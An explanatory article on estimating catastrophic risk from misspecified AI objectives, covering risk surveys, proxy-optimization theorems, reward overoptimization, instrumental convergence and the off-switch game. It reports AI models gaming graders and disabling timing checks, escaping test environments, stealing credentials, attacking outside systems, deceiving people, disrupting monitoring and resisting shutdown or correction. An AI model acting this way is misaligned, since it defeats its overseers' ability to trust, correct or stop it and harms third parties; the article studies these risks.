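# Estimating catastrophic risk from misspecified AI objectives

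## What is being estimated, and what the numbers mean

Most AI systems work towards an objective, such as a score to raise or an error to reduce. People choose these objectives and can leave out things they care about, so a system can meet its objective and still produce results they don't want. Most such failures so far have been small. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have long argued that the failures would become larger if the systems became capable enough, and that the damage could match a pandemic or a nuclear war, or even include human extinction.

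Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people answer different questions and give the answers the same name.

### Objectives, written and trained

Some machines have no objective. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, follows a procedure that its designers expect to leave a clean floor. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will smear it around the living room, as *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) points out. A route planner does have an objective. Its programmers specify a quantity to minimize, such as minutes of travel, and a test for having arrived, and the program searches for the route with the lowest total. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes this as the standard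 model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, also fits this model. Designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the system learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible over time.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), uses chess as an example of a task whose reward anyone can write down exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. The notes contrast chess with nearly everything else people want done. Nobody can list the worth of every situation a household robot or an office assistant might meet, so developers often have the reward learned from human choices. They show people two clips of behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward function so that the preferred clips get higher totals.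 In the usual model, the chance that a person picks clip A over clip B is 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the summed rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If one total is higher by 2, it predicts that people choose that clip about 88% of the time.

A reward fitted this way is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, clicks are a proxy for usefulness, and test scores are a proxy for working code. An objective is misspecified when the goal or reward, as written or as used in training, differs from what its designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right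 but did not make the answers right more often.

Van Roy discusses an agent that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward fitted to people's choices between clips of play. In the game, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people's choices reflect what they expect to come next, so the fitted reward gave value to a step toward the key as if it were worth something in itself. Reaching the top of the ladder was only an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps with other goals. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with many goals, which is why the term appears so often in arguments about catastrophe.

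A trained system can also go wrong when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. This is usually called goal misgeneralization.

### Misspecification, misalignment, misuse and accident

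Misalignment is a broader term than misspecification. It covers any gap between what a system pursues and what its designers or users intend, whether or not the objective is misspecified. The coin agent, for example, was misaligned even though its reward was not misspecified.

Usage of "misalignment" varies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for severe risks from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks). It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. DeepMind uses "knowingly" loosely, since the reason for the harm only has to be somewhere in the system or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it. If the reason lies outside, DeepMind classes the harm as a mistake, which most people would call an accident. For example,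 an assistant might joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. DeepMind considers severe harm from a mistake alone fairly implausible, except possibly in military use or in research that produces a technology nobody recognized as dangerous.

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, and the AI system may work exactly as designed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, and adds systemic risks, which arise from how AI systems interact with economies and institutions, without any single actor intending the harm. Real cases can mix all of these. One of DeepMind's examples is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

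The probability of catastrophe from AI covers misuse and other causes as well as misspecified objectives, so the probability of catastrophe from a misspecified objective can be equal to it or smaller. How much smaller depends on how much of the danger comes from those other causes.

The word misalignment needs similar care, because AI systems are already misaligned in the broad sense. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, an early version of one leading chatbot sent a user a message threatening blackmail and hacking. Nobody had intended that, and no catastrophe followed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, contains the objection that a catastrophe would take misalignment in a much stronger sense. One candidate is a system that values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. Evidence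 of misalignment in the broad sense does not establish misalignment in the stronger sense, which is harder to show.

### Wiener, Bostrom and Russell

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people should check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." His warning applies when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before it is done. He had in view checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them. He argued that the designers of such machines lose track of how the machines reach their decisions, and may not catch up until the job is finished. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsalable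 bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns push-button warfare from war games finds a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything. In one example, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom still ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible," partly because it could help remove other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

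Russell compares a misspecified objective to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which was granted and also turned his food and daughter to gold. The comparison appears in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), next to a short argument about variables that an objective leaves out. By 2022 Russell was stressing that the problem requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not have to become conscious and form its own aims. Russell wrote that, under the standard model, a future in which machines take control is "almost inevitable."

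Nobody could score that as a forecast, although it sounds like a very high probability, because it gives no date and depends on developers keeping to the standard model. Russell wants them to abandon that model and build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask.

### Three kinds of probability

A commuter who notes that the 8:05 train was late on 30 of the last 200 mornings has measured a frequency of 15%. The 200 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison with the next one, and 15% is the base rate, how often the event occurred within that class. Both depend on which past cases the commuter chooses to count. If it snowed on ten of those mornings and the train was late on eight of them, the ten are probably the better class for a snowy day. The base rate is then 80%, but it is based on far fewer mornings.

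Forecasters usually arrive at a figure like a 70% chance of rain tomorrow by running a simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points and counting the runs in which it rains, say 35 out of 50. The figure is as reliable as the simulation, which forecasters can check against the weather every day.

A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something. For example, a person who has left for work might be 90% sure of having locked the front door. A single credence is hard to test, but a large number can be tested together. Someone who says 90% about a thousand different things should be right roughly nine hundred times. Superforecasters are people whose short-range forecasts have been unusually accurate by this sort of measure.

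Nearly all the figures for AI catastrophe are credences, or calculations that start from credences, even when they are presented in charts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study of 272 AI experts that used the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was. MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the results, shows the average for each level. An expert who put 12 points on the worst level reported a 12% credence, which was a judgment rather than a count or the result of a simulation.

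Under deep uncertainty, unlike in roulette, people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces expert disagreement about loss of control to AI to three things experts cannot yet observe: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Anyone can still state a credence, but two well-informed people can give figures that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no agreed procedure for finding out which of them is wrong.

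### How much harm, from what, and by when

The thresholds for catastrophe range from 50 deaths to the deaths of all eight billion people. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the lowest, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted this survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. A single airliner crash could meet the death threshold, while the damage threshold is about five times the total losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025.

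MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, sets a much higher death threshold for "catastrophic" than the Forecasting Research Institute sets for its smallest event, but its financial threshold is no higher. The study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A purely financial disaster of $150 billion would therefore be a catastrophe in the MIT study but only the smallest event in the Institute's classification.

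"Global catastrophe" commonly means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today). The Black Death may have met this threshold, but the 1918 influenza fell short, killing an estimated 3% to 6% of the world's population.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including lasting loss of control to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe, but a survey question about deaths would not count it.

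The Forecasting Research Institute put two of these thresholds to the same panel, so its answers show how far the wording moves the number. These are the answers of the median expert, the one in the middle when all are ranked:

| Event | Assumed AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | none stated | – | 62% | – |
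| AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With the deadline held at 2050, raising the threshold lowers the experts' estimate from 62% to 5% or 1%. With the threshold held at a tenth of humanity and progress rapid, a later deadline raises the estimate from 1% to 10%. The slow and rapid rows are conditional probabilities, which measure how likely the catastrophe is if AI progresses at that pace. They don't measure how likely that pace is, so quoting the 10% without "if progress is rapid" changes the claim.

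The cause of an event matters as much. When asked how the smaller event would happen, forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Much of this would be misuse or accident, so the 62% is very weak evidence about misspecified objectives. The larger event also needs only to be "AI-related"; it doesn't have to involve a misspecified objective.

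Estimating each cause separately makes it easy to combine the estimates incorrectly. The Delphi experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach the catastrophic level by 2030 if companies and governments add no further safeguards, and five of them even with practical safeguards. Adding 10% eighteen times gives 180%, which is impossible. Treating the risks as independent gives 85%, which is also wrong because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For this reason, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned against merging the estimates into one figure.

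People usually give their P(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, without stating the outcome, the deadline or the conditions. Some mean extinction, and others mean any permanent loss of control. Some have 2100 in mind, some the next ten years, and some assume that superintelligence gets built first. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for extinction within a decade. The 10% in the table is for a smaller catastrophe, with a deadline more than sixty years after his, and is conditional on rapid AI progress.

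## How an incomplete objective leads to harm

A route planner that minimizes only travel time will send a driver over a $40 toll bridge to save ten seconds, because its objective doesn't include money. Stuart Russell made a more general argument, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017). He argued that if n variables describe the result of a system's actions and the objective depends on only k of them, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." People who care about one of those variables may hate the result.

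The values become extreme because the objective gives the omitted variables no weight. The planner would pay $4,000 for those ten seconds as readily as $40. But Russell wrote only that this happens "often." The color of the car is also missing from the objective, but the planner leaves it alone because repainting the car saves no time. The planner has a reason to change an omitted variable only when doing so helps with something the objective counts.

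### A town with a budget of 100

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep rising. A human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. The robot has no reason to preserve the attributes that the proxy leaves out, even though it is not hostile to anyone.

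For example, a program divides a town's budget of 100 among housing, transport, schools and clean water. The true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. This gives each good diminishing returns, so raising its amount from 1 to 2 adds as much value as raising it from 50 to 100. The proxy is the same sum without water. The town starts with 15 spent on each good and 40 unspent.

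| Stage | Each counted good | Water | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 15 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Program spends the spare 40 on the counted goods | 28.3 | 15 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Program cuts water to 0.1 and spends the savings | 33.3 | 0.1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy works very well at first. The best possible division, 25 on each good, has a true value of 12.9, and the program reaches 12.7 even though its proxy omits water. The program then cuts water, which adds less than 0.5 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 4.5, leaving the town worse off than at the start. Anyone who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement. A less thorough program might have stopped before this last step, because the gain is so small.

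Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of it for a higher proxy. That lowest value might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which disaster is guaranteed, which is that for every level of well-being, however low, the feasible states of the world that are at least that good form a bounded set. When this holds, every incomplete proxy eventually pushes people below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some level, the guarantee fails. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad.

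### When the proxy does no harm

Small changes to the town's situation remove the harm. If a law requires spending at least 5 on water, the program ends at a true value of 12.0, which is still better than the start. The town ends up worse off than it started only if spending on water falls below about 1.4. If water has its own budget, the program gains nothing by cutting that spending. If the schools have to close without water, the program needs to maintain the water supply to score well on the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this last case by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up resources.

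The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If true value were the total amount spent, moving money from water to schools would not reduce it, and the incomplete proxy would be harmless however much the program moved.

Diminishing returns and shared budgets are common, so those assumptions are easy to accept. It is harder to say how low an omitted good can fall. In real towns, water laws, inspectors and angry residents limit the fall as long as the system cannot get around them. The theorem also assumes that the robot pushes the proxy to its limit, which no existing system does across a whole economy. It therefore shows how a catastrophe could follow from an ordinary oversight, but not how likely that is or when it might happen.

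Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every attribute the objective omits unchanged. The town's program would then stop at 12.7, and in general any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But somebody has to list those attributes for the robot, and the list is presumably long and partly unknown, which is the same problem that made the objective incomplete.

The other remedy is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of some omitted good for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot cuts an omitted good only to use the freed resources for a counted one. People can then make steady progress by always putting into the proxy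 whatever they currently value most per unit of resources. In the town, once the spare 40 is gone, another unit of water is worth nearly twice as much as another unit of schooling, so the residents would add water to the proxy. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people notice, and if it does not interfere with their corrections. In the model, the two remedies combined lead to the best possible state.

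### How much people would have to specify

People might avoid these harms by describing what they want in enough detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much detail that would take. It considers a system capable enough to find the plan that scores best under a fixed objective. The objective scores outcomes rather than actions, and people may write it by hand or fit it to data.

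In the paper's technical sense, an outcome is catastrophic if it is far enough worse than what a system with no knowledge would achieve. A humanoid robot with random controls, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In one of the paper's examples of catastrophe, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a huge blackout, which would be terrible but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

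Their main result is a lower limit on the information, in bits, that an objective must carry about what people want if it is to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable system might face, that it could bring about the one outcome that is easiest to reach overall if it tried. D grows as good outcomes become rarer among all outcomes. The 1/p is there because any one good outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the system needs descriptions of several.

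Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would make specifying one hopeless. Other inputs give a very different answer. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and a system maximizing an arbitrary objective would average about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the lower limit is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would not stop any large developer. The true requirement could be much higher, but we can't use the formula to tell whether specifying a safe objective is feasible until somebody can estimate how rare good outcomes are.

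The proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, but people and trained systems routinely generalize between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes that are equally good. They argue that the requirement stays very large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information beats the harmless baseline as long as something limits how hard the system optimizes. The town's program beat that baseline when it had spent the spare 40 but had not yet touched the water.

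### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true score that they could check cheaply and often, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

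The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. One method the team used was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behavior, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Moving twice as far as the best point therefore wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

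A proxy can be inaccurate without causing the true score to fall. If the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, but by less. The true score fell in the experiment, so either the noise was not well behaved or the proxy was wrong in some more systematic way.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, which consisted of worse answers. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. The gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as that of one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against the view that a more capable system always does more damage when it optimizes a flawed proxy, although two sizes of an old model are limited evidence.

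### Reward hacking since 2025

Newer models can act on the computers that grade them, which gives them other ways to get a high score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organization METR, describes a task in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program looked up the correct answer, which the grading software had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so that it appeared to finish almost instantly.

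Unlike the town's program, which did improve housing at the expense of water, o3 raised its score without doing the work at all. The score did not measure whether o3's program solved the problem.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks. METR considered the behavior fairly benign, because o3 described openly what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

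By June 2026, cheating by an AI model could make a measurement of its abilities unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

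*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time in the institute's cybersecurity tests. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own testing systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other real targets without being asked to, apparently to cheat on tests.

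The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI saw no clear trend. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI catastrophe, lists two benchmarks on which more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions, and one on which they cheated less. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, gives a rate of 0.6% for the related model DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. That comparison suggests that training greatly affects how often models cheat, but it covers only one family of models. The amount of harm a model can do when it cheats has clearly grown.

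Learning to reward hack can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Rogero summarizes it, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting," which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats, but the cheating leads to less of the other bad behavior. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and others have since found gaps in the method.

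*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could hack. In simulations, the model never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack before this training. Afterwards it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after it had described the targets as real. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved well where there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

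The simulations were close to real incidents, and the team thinks reward hacking in training is a plausible cause of those incidents. The experiment shows that a flawed score can be enough to produce serious attacks that no one intended. It cannot show how often ordinary training produces such attacks, because Anthropic deliberately left out its usual precautions.

### Would a very intelligent system know what people meant?

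Chatbots usually understand what people want even when people express it badly, so it seems odd that a far more intelligent system would ruin a town's water supply because its instructions left something out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a version of this objection, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve the goals people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing people.

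Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that the program may understand the problems it causes perfectly well, but they concern things that people left out of its goals, so knowing about them gives it no reason to stop. In Russell's example, a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

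METR's tests provide some evidence for Russell's side. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics chip, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR tried adding different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. With the original prompt, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs, compared with 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended and 80% when asked not to cheat. Even when the prompt described the work as helping Alzheimer's research, o3 planned to hack in 70% of runs. METR thinks o3 could probably tell that this story was artificial, so it may behave differently when the stakes are real.

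Models are not always aware that they are cheating. On some tasks, o3 consistently judged that its hacks were what the user wanted, and the models AISI questioned described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of these models may have misunderstood the rules.

Understanding people can help make a system safe, but Russell's reply shows that it is not enough. Developers train models to act on what users mean, and where that training works, the model's knowledge of people fills in what the instructions omit. The two Claude models with no detected exploits in Thaman's benchmark suggest that training can work, at least on tasks of that kind. Russell relies on the same possibility. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* explains that machines that stay uncertain about what people want would have to learn it from people's choices. So the disagreement with Brooks is mostly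 about whether a system will act on its understanding when ignoring it would earn a high score, and current models sometimes do act on it in such cases.

Another suggestion is to let the machine choose its own goals. Russell points out that the machine would need criteria for choosing, and those criteria could be incomplete, just as an objective can.

### Does the argument apply to systems that learn?

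Developers train a modern language model on text, adjust it with human feedback and reinforcement learning, and then usually freeze it. They don't give it a formula to maximize forever, so someone could fairly object that the theorems describe a kind of machine that nobody builds. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system does not explicitly optimize an objective when people use it, and they leave open when such a system is safe.

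The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and a formula from Gao and colleagues' work fit the results well. The comparisons served as the proxy, and too much training on them made the answers worse.

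Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think training makes the problem worse, because developers cannot choose what a trained system wants. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, without understanding what the numbers mean. Many different sets of drives could produce the same good behavior in training, and which set a system ends up with depends on details that nobody controls. The differences appear later, when the system has options that it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. A taste for sweet food once helped with that, but people kept the taste and invented sweeteners without calories. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would end up wanting things that have little to do with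 what its makers rewarded, and keeping humans alive would not be the best way to get them.

The first part of this argument has decent support. The agent that went to the coin's old location had learned a goal its designers did not choose. Rogero describes models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans that instead learned to recognize hospitals where pneumonia was common, and then did badly on unfamiliar scans. When OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, its reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT brought up goblins unusually often, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted.

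The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes much further than the claim that developers cannot choose a system's goals precisely. Someone who accepts the second claim can still think developers will get close enough, or that the system's drives will be too modest or too muddled to threaten anyone. Developers can also test a model, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution involved no such checks. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on this kind of correction failing. Qi and colleagues give some reason to worry that it might, because a member of the team reports that their model's misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary tests of behavior.

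The same experiment is some evidence against the idea that trained goals will be alien. The model tried to satisfy its grader, which is close to what its training rewarded. Rogero also reports work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3, as training went on, increasingly favored the grading program when it conflicted with human instructions. In these cases the learned goal was quite near the goal in the training setup, including its mistakes. The trouble therefore came from a misspecified objective, in the form of a faulty score, and better scoring could have prevented some of it.

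Trained systems still differ from the robot in the theorem, which never stops. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that their model pursued reward beyond its current task. But within that task it would carry out a long series of attacks, so the possible harm depends on how long the task lasts and what the system can access during it.

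## How a wrong objective could become impossible to correct

If the town's residents notice their taps running dry, they can stop the program, restore the water budget and write a better objective. They would have lost some months of clean water, which is bad but far from a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, the program would have to resist correction, have enough power to succeed, and do damage that people could not repair.

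An AI system may resist correction, have great power, or do permanent damage, and none of these follows from the others. A program that resists correction but controls only a spreadsheet is a problem that IT staff can handle. A powerful program that accepts correction might do terrible damage before anyone reacts, but people could then stop it and start rebuilding. The damage becomes permanent if the system stays in control, or if it has destroyed whatever people would need to recover.

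Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review several ways a system could get the necessary power. It might be far better than people at useful things such as making money, developing weapons or spreading misinformation. It might run as a huge number of cooperating copies, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power over, as a military would if it let AI systems control its drones. A system with that much power could disempower people to stop them interfering, or take resources they need to live.

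Bales and colleagues accept that companies have a reason to design these systems carefully, since a catastrophe would be bad for business, but point out that careful designers still have to foresee the misbehavior. Competition may also leave them little time to look for it. And a system might behave well during development and become dangerous only after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

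### Omohundro's drives

An AI system could resist correction even if nobody gave it that goal. The standard explanation comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that even a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

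Omohundro expected capable systems to try to improve themselves, reason consistently, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected them to protect their goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to collect and preserve books, and an arsonist wants to reprogram it to enjoy burning them. The machine would resist because it would judge the change by its current goal, under which the change would be a disaster. Correcting a misspecified objective also changes the machine's goal, so the machine would resist the correction for the same reason.

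He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom later gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals help with a wide variety of final goals. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system that proves mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

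The items on Omohundro's list can conflict. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that a system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether a very intelligent system would keep an arbitrary goal. They argue that the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

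Omohundro also predicted that systems would guard against "counterfeit utility," a high score without the thing the score is supposed to measure. Recent models that hack their rewards seem to do the opposite. If we explain this by saying that the score itself had become their goal, and so was not counterfeit, almost any behavior would fit the prediction. Arepo (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the idea of instrumental convergence too loosely to yield clear predictions, and that its best interpretation predicts AI behavior poorly.

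### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell (2017) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would let a person switch it off. Their machine, the kind Russell recommends, tries to achieve what the person wants but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose an office program has a plan to move a company's files to cheaper storage. It estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the manager and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the manager cares about privacy. The program can go ahead, switch itself off, or show the manager the plan and wait. The manager knows which value is correct and will switch the program off if the plan is bad.

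| Choice | Plan is good (70%) | Plan is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the manager | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best by a wide margin, because the manager stops the plan in exactly the cases where the program would want someone to stop it. The same reasoning works for any belief about the plan's value U:

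E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting for a person who always chooses correctly. The right side is the best the program can expect if it decides alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the program thinks U could be either positive or negative. If it is certain that the plan is good, waiting and going ahead both have an expected value of 10, so it has no incentive to wait.

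Real managers make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the manager makes the wrong choice in either case. Waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than going ahead if e is below about 46%. A program this uncertain should therefore defer even to a rather poor judge. If the program is 99% sure that its plan is good, it should defer only to a manager who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance that the manager will err is a reason to bypass the manager.

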